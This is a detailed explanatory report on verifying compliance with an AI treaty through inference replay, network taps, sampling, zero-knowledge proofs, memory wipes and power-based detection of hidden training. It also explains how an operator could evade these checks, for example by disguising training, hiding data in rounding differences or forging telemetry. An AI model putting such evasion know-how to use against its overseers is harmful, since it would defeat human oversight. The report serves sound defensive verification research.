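The most direct way to check a result is to compute it again. If the operator declares that a particular model gave a certain answer to a certain prompt, someone can run that model on the same prompt and compare the answers. Researchers call this replay, re-execution or recomputation. A substituted model would normally give a different answer.

Some researchers think a treaty between rival states will need this kind of check, and that classifying signals won't be enough. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most detailed case for this view.

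### What a total leaves out

Cankaya lists rules that the United States and China might agree on. Developers would keep their models' written reasoning readable to humans, register every version of a model during and after training, get approval before using a model even internally, and block uses such as covert influence campaigns. A verifier could learn very little about compliance from a model's total training compute or the share of a cluster's time spent on training alone, because a cluster that ran only inference could break most of these rules.

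He therefore wants evidence that uniquely identifies every forward pass. He considers running an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. The methods in earlier sections would be nearly useless against it, because a model draws power in much the same way whatever the user asks about. He argues that a system that could detect forbidden uses by replaying the work could also detect unapproved models and covert training.

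How much this counts against signals depends on the rules. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the main question about a cluster is whether it is training a model, and a classifier or signature check provides evidence on that. Cankaya asks readers whether capturing every forward pass is too ambitious. But replay has an advantage even under a simple ban on training, because rearranging a computation can change its power signal but doesn't make a false declaration reproduce the recorded output.

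### Training transcripts

Shavit's 2023 proposal applied replay to the steps of a training run. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, containing the code, the settings, the data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). The check then works roughly like this:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and saves a hash of it.
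2. An inspector collects the saved hashes from a sample of chips.
3. The developer produces the transcript of the run that each hash came from.
4. The inspector re-runs some stretches of the transcript and checks that each leads from one checkpoint to the next.

A developer that trained an undeclared model would have hashes on its chips that matched no declared run. It could invent a harmless training transcript to explain those hashes, but when the inspector re-ran the invented steps, they would not produce weights that matched the hashes. Shavit also wanted governments to track the supply of chips, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

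The hashes would be useful even without replay. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* describes a version in which a small processor on the GPU's circuit board hashes the weights on their way to the chip and keeps a list of the hashes. A server that only runs finished models might use a few thousand different sets of weights, while training produces a new set at every step. According to the post, the method is imperfect, but manufacturers can change a board or its firmware much later in a product's development than they can change the chip.

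### Following one request through Cankaya's system

Shavit's scheme depends on firmware inside the chip. Cankaya instead collects the evidence from the network cables, so that a verifier could add the system to existing data centres within weeks or months. For a single user request, it would work as follows:

1. The prompt enters a group of servers over a fibre link, and the answer leaves over the same link. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, computes hashes of everything it sees.
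2. The hashes go to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself on site and writes a manifest, which states what each stretch of traffic was.
3. At some later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the operator to explain them.
4. The operator sends the matching traffic, with the settings needed for replay, into an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre.
5. These computers check the traffic against the hashes, run the declared model on the prompt again, and compare the result with the recorded answer. They can also screen the content for forbidden uses.
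6. A very short verdict leaves the room. If everything is in order, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The operator can't fabricate a replacement record after learning which sample the verifier has chosen, because the new record wouldn't match the hash. The verifier can also re-screen old records with better software, so anyone planning to cheat would have to guess what future software might detect.

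If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check. A replay that gives a different answer is more ambiguous, since the cause could be a lie about the model, a software fault, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya warns that a treaty would collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but also that operators could easily excuse cheating if every mismatch were put down to a fault. He proposes that the parties agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure, but leaves their content to be decided politically.

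*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya and four co-authors published in April 2026, describes the tap's design. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Tapping the links inside would be much harder, because they carry far more data.

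This makes the system better suited to inference than to training. A few hundred GPUs can serve a model without exchanging much data with the rest of the cluster, so the verifier can put taps around each group. For a large training run, the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one group, or tap the fast internal links and record only random samples of their traffic.

### How many samples are enough

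Replaying everything would require a second cluster of about the same size. Sampling makes the method affordable. Suppose the verifier replays a randomly chosen share s of all recorded computations, and k of them are illicit. Each illicit computation escapes with probability 1 − s, so the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If the verifier replays one computation in 1,000, then s = 0.001:

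| Illicit computations | Chance of catching at least one |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Cankaya uses the same formula to find how many checks a verifier needs. If 3,000 random checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, so checking takes a smaller share of the compute as the cluster grows.

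A training run needs so many computations that even very sparse sampling would be enough to detect it. Suppose the rules limit each computation to 10^14 operations, about what a model with 50 billion parameters needs to process 1,000 tokens. A hidden run at the treaty threshold of 10^24 operations would then take at least ten billion computations. A verifier who replayed only one in a billion would expect to sample about ten of them, and would have less than a 0.01% chance of missing them all.

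An operator that wants to keep its cheating secret fails if the verifier catches it once. Cryptographers call such an opponent a covert adversary, and Cankaya's design assumes that even a hostile government is one. Sampling would not deter a government that was ready to leave the treaty openly.

The formula also assumes that replay always exposes a false record and that the illicit work appears in the records. A verifier can't sample a computation that the operator never recorded. The taps are meant to catch unrecorded work, since such work is of little use unless its results leave the servers, and everything that leaves has to match a declared computation. But if replay can't predict the traffic exactly, the operator might hide results in the unpredictable part.

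### Getting exactly the same numbers

Running the same model on the same prompt twice can give different numbers, because computers round the result of each addition, which makes the total depend on the order. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU divides long sums among many threads, so the order of addition can change with the chip, the software, the number of GPUs that share the model and the number of requests processed together.

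A verifier could accept small differences. Cankaya notes that an existing method, DiFR, can determine with high statistical confidence whether a declared model produced a given text. But this tolerance lets a dishonest operator explain away small mismatches and hide some information. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, adds that the operator could use unverifiable rounding errors to cover up software changes that make room for hidden computation.

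His solution is to let the operator run its software at full speed, provided that it avoids operations whose order is left to chance and records everything else that affects rounding:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format that the server uses
- how the operator divides the model among GPUs
- the versions of the software and any custom kernels
- the batch size (the number of requests processed together) at each forward pass.

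Only the batch size changes while the server is running, so the continuous part of the record is one whole number per pass. With this information, another computer can do the additions in the original order and get an identical result, even on a different kind of chip, so the check either passes or fails.

Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay with an emulator for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, running on a standard software library. He describes the emulator as an unoptimised proof of concept. Commercial servers run much larger models on custom software, so the demonstration does not show how much work exact replay would take in a real data centre.

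An operator could instead switch to deterministic software, which always adds numbers in the same order. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that doing so slows its software by about 5%.

### Who runs the replay computers

The replay computers need the operator's weights and its users' conversations. Computers supplied by the verifier might leak this confidential data, while computers supplied by the operator might be rigged to approve any workload.

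The two sides could try to build a computer that both trust, but Cankaya recommends that the field give this very low priority. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the impurities in its silicon. The change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya says they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

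His design uses at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same data and do the same work, and the system releases a verdict only if they agree. The verifier can trust the verdict because its own computers reached it too. To protect its secrets, the operator can check each output before the verifier sees it and confirm that it contains only what the parties agreed on. A malicious computer could still leak information one bit at a time by deliberately causing disagreements, so the parties would need to limit how many they tolerate.

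Each side would also struggle to secure a computer powerful enough to run a large model. Cankaya therefore splits the job between a very simple computer that the side trusts and an ordinary AI server that it doesn't. The simple computer gives the server the input but not the operator's declared answer. A compromised server can't copy an answer it hasn't received, so it has to do the computation to pass the check.

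Nobody appears to have built the complete system. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a status report by Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on several of the components. According to this summary, there has been significant progress on the algorithms, but securing the replay servers and ensuring that the taps are correctly installed are both "not on track". Attempts to attack a replay system have not begun, though they would be the best test of whether it works.

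### What if the replayed program is training?

A matching replay proves that a given program produced a given output from a given input. A training step replayed on the same batch of training data would also match, so the verifier needs a separate way to establish that the program isn't training.

The simplest way is to keep a list of approved programs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes this in Plan A, its recommendation for how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the delay lasts until 2040. The replay servers would run only approved inference software with approved weights, so if a training step were declared as inference, the replay would not match the original.

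An approved list suits a small number of stable models. But, as with approved kernel hashes, somebody has to check every new version and might miss training hidden in an obscure program. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given behaviour. A verifier could get around this by accepting only programs written in a restricted form.

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026), Reuter and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require the verifier to read the program. They call a data centre's work compartmentalized if it divides into separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and limited compute. Inference has this property because, once the weights and software are fixed, the server can produce any answer from its prompt with modest compute.

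Frontier training needs far more input data than inference does. A prompt of a million tokens takes up roughly two megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, needs a million times as much data, and the final weights depend on all of it. Declaring each training step as a separate computation would still leave large inputs, because each step also needs the current weights and the optimiser's stored statistics. For a model with a trillion parameters, these come to about ten terabytes, or about five million times the size of the prompt.

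Under this approach, the operator could run the replays on its own hardware, because the verifier only has to confirm that each computation stays within the limits. This would avoid most of the risk to the operator's secrets. The approach presumably also requires that the operator change the fixed weights only rarely, since each change could bring in the result of a training step.

Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their checks during a frontier training run, even if it used training algorithms designed to evade the checks. This theoretical claim covers all possible algorithms, so its strength depends on the proofs and on how tightly a verifier can set the limits without disrupting ordinary inference.

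The test also can't show what happens to the output. In reinforcement learning, an operator could generate the model's answers on the monitored cluster, where this is ordinary inference, and update the weights on a much smaller hidden cluster. The operator could then bring the new weights back to the monitored cluster unless the verifier also controlled what entered the servers.

### Slower networks and empty memory

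Plan A backs up replay with physical limits that make training difficult even if some of it escapes the checks. Racks in an AI data centre usually have two networks. The back-end network carries gradients and other large objects between racks, and the front-end network carries prompts and answers. Plan A would remove the back-end network. The verifier would also have to limit the speed of the front-end network, or the operator could send gradients over that instead.

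Suppose, for illustration, that each rack is limited to sending ten megabytes a second. Text is so compact that this would be enough for a lot of conversation. But a gradient for a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter and would need almost 28 hours to leave the rack, so ordinary training would practically stop.

An operator could respond by using training methods that require less communication. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained on 20 groups of chips that exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146. With the same compression, an update for the trillion-parameter model would take about 46 minutes to send. If the 30 steps took five minutes, communication would make training about ten times slower. That would be a serious handicap for a commercial developer, but perhaps not for a government. Nobody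 has published a test of such methods with the thousands of groups that a frontier run might need.

Memory wipes would make low-communication training harder. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data and then asks for the contents of random locations. A server that had secretly kept something else would lack space for all the random data, and would answer wrongly or too slowly. After the wipe, the operator reloads only approved weights. The wipe erases any progress a hidden run had stored in the server, and that progress can be restored only over the slow network. At ten megabytes a second, restoring a training state of ten terabytes would take more than eleven days.

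The difficulty is that memory wipes are slow. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, which reports first experiments on H200 GPUs, puts the time to wipe a GB200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, at about 24 hours. Slow disks account for nearly all of that. Amodo estimates that wiping one GB200 compute tray without disks would take about 43 minutes. A verifier could require operators to keep disks outside the monitored servers, which would also keep out the spare storage inside solid-state disks that ordinary software can't reach or wipe. Even then, a server wiped for 43 minutes every day would lose 3% of its working time.

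*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a much higher standard. Its author would be confident that inference verification substantially slowed training only if it achieved at least one of the following:

- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of a cluster's computation, or a similar proof for its memory;
- memory wipes every few minutes;
- replay precise enough to leave less than 0.01% of the output's capacity available for hidden messages.

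The author knew of no prototype that met any of these. Amodo's estimate of 43 minutes is still much too long for the wipes, and exact replay of a small model is only a step towards the precision required.

Some designers would rely on the network limits alone. In Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the operator divides its GPUs into small groups, and a device throttles each group's traffic to a level high enough for inference but too low for frontier training. A router also sends each user request to a random group, so the operator can't easily use a chain of groups to train one model. This method requires no replay and no access to the content of the traffic. However, the verifier can't use it to learn which model is running or what people use the model for, so it wouldn't satisfy most of the rules on Cankaya's list.

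### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The operator could prove that the model whose weights have a certain hash produced a certain answer, and the verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights. This would remove the need for a secure room or a replay server that handles secrets. Cankaya thinks that once such proofs are efficient enough, they could replace his evaluation computers.

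These proofs are still slow to generate. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a forward pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass involves about 5 × 10^13 operations, which the same GPU could do in well under a second, so the proof took over a thousand times as long as the pass.

Checking only a sample of passes makes this proving time less of a problem. Producing 3,000 such proofs would take about 670 GPU-hours, or 0.3% of what 10,000 GPUs provide in a day. If the verifier chose the passes at random and all the proofs were valid, it could be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the day's passes were falsely declared. Proofs would take longer for frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters, though Cankaya notes that zkLLM's proving time grows more slowly than model size.

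The proofs have other problems. They work with whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from those of a GPU, which brings back the rounding problem. Proving the GPU's exact rounding is possible in principle, but Cankaya calls doing it efficiently an open problem. Most systems hide the weights but reveal the model's architecture, which developers also consider secret. A mistake in translating the model into a form suitable for proof could also let an operator prove a false statement.

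Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to a record of every intermediate step of a computation, then reveals only a few randomly chosen paths through it. In tests on the language model Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, the method greatly reduced proving times, which had been on the order of minutes. The verifier sees the sampled steps, so the method gives up some secrecy as well as some certainty.

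Most of this work concerns inference. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that developers could also prove facts about a training run, such as how much compute it used. They think developers would accept a slowdown of a few per cent but not a doubling of the cost. Keeping the slowdown that small would be hard, given the overheads others have measured for inference.

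### Replay beside power measurements

A treaty could use both replay and signals. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own if fully implemented. One layer uses security functions built into the chips, such as attestation. A second uses external network taps, whose records a verifier can check by replay, and a third uses external analogue sensors that measure properties such as power draw. The other three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues recommend using several layers because a cheater would then have to defeat all of them.

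Replay and power measurement also compensate for each other's main weakness. Power measurement responds to undeclared work that replay would miss, and replay can confirm declared work that power measurement can't verify.

The combination could be more precise than either method alone. Part of the uncertainty in Kimpson and colleagues' bound on hidden computation comes from not knowing how much energy the declared work should use. A verifier who re-ran that work could measure its energy use and reduce this uncertainty. Most of the remaining uncertainty would be about how little energy an operator could use to do the hidden work.

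## Whether disguised work must still stand out

Rahman and Tajdari think energy use gives the verifier a lasting advantage, because an operator can rearrange a hidden training run but can't run one without using energy. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference because of the backward pass, and they conclude that it also takes three times the energy. An operator could move this energy use to another time or train on fewer tokens, but could avoid it only by giving up the weight updates that make the work training. In support, they cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure data centres, where inference draws less power than training. They also speculate that classifiers will rely more on energy as evaders learn to defeat other features.

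Kimpson and colleagues calculated that power measurements alone only weakly constrain how much hidden work a machine could be doing. The two papers are consistent on the physics, because Rahman and Tajdari's claim is about the energy each token needs, while a meter measures the energy of everything the machine does.

### Three times the energy per token

The factor of three is reasonable for ordinary training, but it is closer to two for LoRA fine-tuning. The verifier can't use either ratio without knowing how many tokens the cluster processed.

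Suppose inference uses one unit of energy per million tokens and training uses three. An operator declares that it served 900 million tokens in an hour, which should take 900 units. In fact, it served 600 million and trained on another 100 million, which also takes 600 + 300 = 900 units. A verifier with only a power meter would see nothing wrong, but one with an independent count of the served tokens would notice that 300 million were missing.

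Even a correct token count might not be enough, because the energy inference uses per token varies. Scher and Thiergart note that chips draw more power in prefill than in decode. The energy per token in decode also depends on how many users share each step, since the GPU has to read the model's weights whether it serves one user or a hundred. If a cluster used 20% more energy than expected, the cause could be hidden training or low demand that left few users per step.

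The ratio also counts operations, and the energy cost of an operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues base their analysis on this variation.

### How much hidden work a power reading allows

Their model of a chip's power draw is

P = rF + P₀

Here P is the power, r is the energy used per operation, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is the overhead, such as idle draw and cooling. The verifier measures only P. Suppose a GPU draws 400 watts, of which 100 are overhead. If each operation uses 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), the GPU performs 300 trillion operations a second, but if each uses 1.5 picojoules, it performs 200 trillion. Both workloads draw the same power, so a more accurate meter wouldn't distinguish them.

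The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data values, how far the data has to travel from memory, and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On an NVIDIA A100, changing the number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and changing the data values changed it by a factor of almost two. The location of the data changed it by only 4%, though Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in work that depends heavily on memory.

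They assume that the operator can't forge the meter's reading and that the declared work really ran. The verifier then knows the number of declared operations, but not exactly how much energy they used. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it has to accept any total up to the highest that the declared work could plausibly need. A dishonest operator benefits most if the declared work is actually as cheap as possible, because the difference in energy is then available for hidden work:

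hidden operations ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × declared operations + ΔE₀] / r_cov

Dividing both sides by the machine's capacity, the number of operations it could perform at full speed in the same period, gives the energy limit:

β_energy = h(r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + b

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which gives a capacity limit:

β_capacity = γ(1 − h)

The bound β is the smaller of the two.

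| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | Share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up |
| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest plausible energy cost of a declared operation |
| r_cov | Lowest energy cost of a hidden operation |
| ΔE₀ | Difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy |
| b | Overhead term, equal to ΔE₀ / (r_cov × capacity) |
| γ | Peak speed in the hidden work's number format, divided by peak speed in the declared work's format |
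| β | Most hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a share of capacity |

A hypothetical machine uses half its capacity for declared work, so h = 0.5. A declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.4 picojoules, a hidden one uses at least 0.8, and the overhead term is 0.05. Both kinds of work use the same number format, so γ = 1. The energy limit is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.30, and the capacity limit is 0.5. β is the smaller of the two, 0.30, so hidden work could take up to 30% of the machine's total capacity without being detected by the meter.

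If the verifier could narrow the range of declared energy values from 0.4 picojoules to 0.05, the energy limit would fall to about 0.08. More than half of that limit would come from the overhead, so narrowing the range further would do little to lower it.

The operator also chooses how busy to keep the machine with declared work. A machine that does almost no declared work has plenty of spare time but little legitimate energy use to disguise undeclared work, while a fully occupied machine has no time for undeclared work. With the original range of energy use, the worst case for the verifier is at h = 0.63, where the time and energy limits both equal 0.37. The verifier should quote this worst case as its guarantee, because it can't expect the operator to choose a more favorable level.

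### The A100 measurements

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100 GPUs. They assumed that the verifier could confirm that the declared work used a 16-bit number format. Declared operations then used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, and hidden 8-bit operations used as little as 0.51. The worst-case bound was 1.16.

The bound can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in operations in the declared format, and an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the verifier also knew that any hidden work used a 16-bit format, which Kimpson and colleagues consider likely for frontier training, the bound would be 0.66.

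The worst case occurs when declared work uses 42% of capacity. On a busier machine, the lack of free time limits hidden work more tightly than the energy reading does, so the meter does not lower the bound. A data centre that keeps its expensive chips busy might well operate in that range.

The figure of 1.16 may be too pessimistic. It combines the declared work that uses the least energy, the lowest overhead and the hidden work that uses the least energy, and a real schedule may not be able to achieve all three at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also looked for a schedule that would pass the verifier's test. They compared pairs of ten-second runs with the same declared work and almost the same total energy, where one run in each pair also contained hidden operations. The most hidden work that passed was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, and the repeat of that run that used the most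 energy was less than 1% below the alarm threshold. The worst case for this meter is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

The 0.41 figure counts operations, however, and doesn't show that anyone could hide that much training. The hidden operations used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy used to multiply zeros. When Kimpson and colleagues ran 8-bit transformer layers on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. At that rate, the same energy would have been enough for hidden work equal to only about 0.09 of capacity.

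A verifier with more information can do much better. Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---:|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden work is limited to two measured kinds of transformer computation | 0.071 |
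| The GPU was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row is the hardest to achieve because the verifier would have to know the operator's clock speed, which determines the voltage and therefore the energy use. Without knowing the clock speed, rerunning the work hardly helps, and the bound stays near 1. A verifier could in principle get the clock speed from a signed reading by the chip, a rule that fixes it, or an antenna beside the rack, but Kimpson and colleagues say none of these is ready to use.

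The verifier's hardware must also closely match the operator's. The bound of 0.34 assumes that the two differ by 0.05 picojoules per operation. That seems reasonable for GPUs of the same type, since measurements on three more A100s agreed with the original to within 2% to 3%. If the two differed by 0.2 picojoules per operation, the figure Kimpson and colleagues use for hardware from another vendor, the bound would be 0.54.

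The third row is an assumption about what the operator would want to run, and the verifier can't check it. The fourth is fairly safe, since a working GPU can't have the overhead of one that has been off for a while. So 0.059 is the uncertainty that would remain under favourable conditions, and a verifier couldn't offer it as a guarantee against every kind of hidden work.

Whether any of these bounds is useful depends on the rule being enforced. Suppose, for illustration, that they applied to all 10,000 H100s in the running example. With β at 0.34, the meter couldn't rule out a hidden run that reached the proposed treaty's threshold of 10^24 operations in about five and a half days. With β at 0.059, a hidden run would need about a month to reach that threshold and more than eight years to reach the old US threshold of 10^26. A power bound could therefore support a rule about the very largest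 runs, but it would be much too loose for the treaty.

These numbers come from one model of GPU, and Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter. An external meter would also measure cooling and power-supply losses, which would loosen the bound.

The bound also ignores how the power draw changes over time. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that these changes could still reveal what kind of work is running, even if not how much. The classifiers and the signature check rely on such changes. Rahman and Tajdari's physical argument guarantees that hidden training uses physical resources, but not that it leaves a recognisable pattern. An operator might be able to alter the pattern, and is more likely to succeed if it knows which features the detector uses.

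### Who gets to see the detector

Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader access to their classifier's internals only in the fifth and last round of their experiment. They call such access a "disaster scenario for governance", equivalent to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing the classifier.

The description suits a cloud provider that monitors its own customers. The provider can keep its classifier private, so a customer who wanted to examine it would have to steal it or slowly infer how it works from the jobs it flags.

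Two rival states, by contrast, would probably both insist on inspecting the detector before signing an agreement. A government accused of secret training would want to check that the detector had worked properly and that nobody had rigged it to produce accusations. Before allowing a foreign instrument into its data centres, it would also want to check that the instrument could not spy on them. The operator would then have white-box access to the detector, so treaty designers should treat this as the normal case.

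Arms control offers a partial precedent for rivals agreeing to share technical information that they would normally protect. Scher and colleagues point out that the parties to START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, shared almost all the telemetry from their missile tests. They also had to provide any playback equipment and formatting information that the other side needed to interpret it. However, the inspected party was explaining its own data. An AI treaty would also require the inspector to explain how it reached its judgements, and those explanations would make cheating easier.

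Rahman and Tajdari have also released their classifier and invited other researchers to attack it. This is good scientific practice, but if a regulator used the published version, evaders would have white-box access to it from the first day. Retraining it on private recordings would restore some secrecy in a domestic scheme, but not under a treaty that required both sides to see each new version.

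We can learn little about this situation from the experiments on single GPUs. In the telemetry study, the evader never saw the retrained classifier, so the detection rates of 43% to 87% on new white-box disguises could be lower against an operator who always had the latest version. Kimpson didn't test the signature check against an operator who adapts to it, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes its attacks as initial insights rather than a comprehensive evaluation.

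*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* comes closest to the treaty case. It assumes the operator knows the detector, its settings, its alarm threshold and the meter's specification. The detector still caught most disguised runs within a day, but the power traces were simulated.

### Secret schedules for a public detector

The two sides could agree on a public inspection method, while the verifier keeps secret from the operator which GPUs it will inspect and when. This is most useful for checks, such as replay or detailed recordings, that take too many resources to run on every GPU all the time.

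*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which inspectors look for nuclear warheads in a large constellation of satellites. If they inspect a small random fraction of the satellites, the chance that they find nothing is approximately

(1 − κf)^D

where f is the fraction inspected, D is the number of warheads, and κ is the chance that an inspection recognises a warhead. The earlier formula for replay is the special case in which κ = 1.

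In the running example, 1,000 of the 10,000 GPUs secretly train a model. Suppose the verifier inspects a random 1% of the cluster, or 100 GPUs. If the verifier has a 43% chance of detecting the training on each of the secretly training GPUs it inspects, the operator has only about a 1% chance of escaping. If a better disguise lowers the chance of detection per GPU to 1%, the operator escapes about 90% of the time. A secret inspection schedule can make up for a mediocre detector, but not for one that almost always misses the disguised work.

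The formula also assumes no false alarms. The satellite inspectors would rule these out with a second inspection that looks for a gamma-ray afterglow. With a 3% false-positive rate, 100 inspections of an honest cluster would produce about three flags, compared with about seven for the example cluster at the 43% rate. Seven flags would be a good reason to investigate further, but they wouldn't justify an accusation on their own.

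Random sampling, like replay, works much better against large violations than small ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that an audit of one item in ten would include at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a single bad item only 10% of the time. Sampling would therefore help less against a small fine-tuning job that gave a model a dangerous skill.

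Keeping the schedule of checks secret adds little when a power meter runs continuously, because the verifier already examines every window. If a disguise reliably fools the detector, the operator can keep using it. But when checks are occasional, an operator who doesn't know when they will come has to maintain the disguise, and bear its overhead, the whole time.

### What evasion costs, and who would pay

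Rahman and Tajdari conclude that if the hardware protects the readings, the only disguises left to an evader are economically "unviable at frontier scale". But they didn't measure the costs of those disguises, and they list the performance penalty of white-box evasion as a question for future work.

The best evidence on how disguise affects training comes from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which tested eight kinds of disguise at different strengths. In 43 of the 46 combinations, the detector still caught at least 95% of the five-minute windows. Only two versions of one kind of disguise hid more than half of the windows. Neither reduced the number of tokens the GPUs processed per second, but the model learned less from each token.

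| Disguise | Five-minute windows hidden | Runs caught after a day | Extra compute to train an equally good model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less costly version | 73% | 87% | 93% |
| More costly version | 55% | 100% | 267% |

The researchers measured the extra compute by training a language model with only 30 million parameters on a single A100, so the figure for a frontier model could be quite different. The figure is also for the best disguise they found, and an operator with more time and money might find one that needs less compute. When they tuned the training settings separately for honest and disguised training, the extra compute for the more efficient version of the disguise fell from 93% to 81%.

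The slowdowns in the experiments with a probe on one H200 were in a similar range, 28% to 69%. At these slowdowns, the same training would need 39% to 223% more GPU time.

The added expense and delay could strongly deter a company. The hidden run on 1,000 GPUs would take about 104 days instead of 54 to reach the same result, even with the disguise that slows it less. The company would pay nearly twice as much for a model that arrived seven weeks late, and would still risk getting caught. Its competitors might have released something better by then, unless the ban had stopped them too.

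The extra compute and time needed to disguise training are less likely to deter a determined state. It can pay for the compute, and the delay matters least when a treaty is working, because if other countries have stopped training, a government that cheats at half speed still finishes first.

The inefficiency of disguised training still helps the verifier indirectly, because the operator has to use more GPUs or train for longer. Suppose that each inspection has a 5% chance of recognising the disguise and the verifier again samples 1% of the cluster. An operator who hides training on 1,000 GPUs has a 61% chance of escaping detection. If the disguise needs 93% more compute, the operator would have to use 1,930 GPUs to finish just as quickly, which would lower that chance to 38%. If the operator kept to 1,000 GPUs and took longer, the verifier would have more days to inspect them.

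Using several kinds of evidence, as Baker and colleagues recommend, could make work even harder to disguise. Rahman and Tajdari expect the burdens of evasion to add up when an operator has to deceive monitors on the chip, in the cluster and across the whole facility. This is plausible because a disguise that smooths out one signal may disturb another. Some of their telemetry disguises, for example, raised the power draw of the rest of the computer. But the published measurements cover evading only one detector at a time, so nobody knows how much harder it would be to deceive two together.

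The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a simpler provision for a state that would accept almost any penalty to disguise its work. If the treaty organisation decides it can't adequately verify how a country uses some of its AI chips, the country has to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods are used to verify that they stay off. Checking whether a chip is running is much easier than checking what it is running, but the country also loses all the permitted uses of those chips.

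## Whether the readings can be trusted

The detection rates for telemetry all come from genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari ran the GPUs themselves, so nobody had a reason to falsify the data. An inspector who receives readings from somebody else's cluster can't be sure they are genuine. If the operator's software reports 300 watts when a GPU draws 600, even a classifier that makes no errors on genuine readings can give the wrong answer.

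### From the sensor to the verifier

A sensor on or near the chip measures power. Firmware, the low-level code on the GPU's own small processors, collects the reading. The driver, which extends the host computer's operating system, requests the reading from the firmware, and NVML passes it to the monitoring program. That program sends it over a network to the verifier.

| Step | Who controls it when the suspect is a cloud tenant | Who controls it when the suspect is the operator |
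|---|---|---|
| Sensors and counters | Chip maker designs them, provider holds the chip | Chip maker designs them, operator holds the chip |
| GPU firmware | Chip maker | Chip maker, unless the operator breaks its protection |
| Driver and operating system | Provider | Operator |
| NVML and monitoring program | Provider | Operator |
| Network to the verifier | Provider | Operator, at least within its own site |

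A cloud provider can largely trust its own telemetry because the tenant usually controls none of the steps that produce it. The main exceptions are bare-metal machines and virtual machines that have a whole GPU to themselves, where the tenant runs the driver. A regulator who relies on the provider's reports also has to trust the provider.

An outside inspector has much less reason to trust the readings, because the operator controls everything that handles them after the firmware. Monfared and colleagues note that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. This takes no special equipment, since a fake version of NVML could return saved readings.

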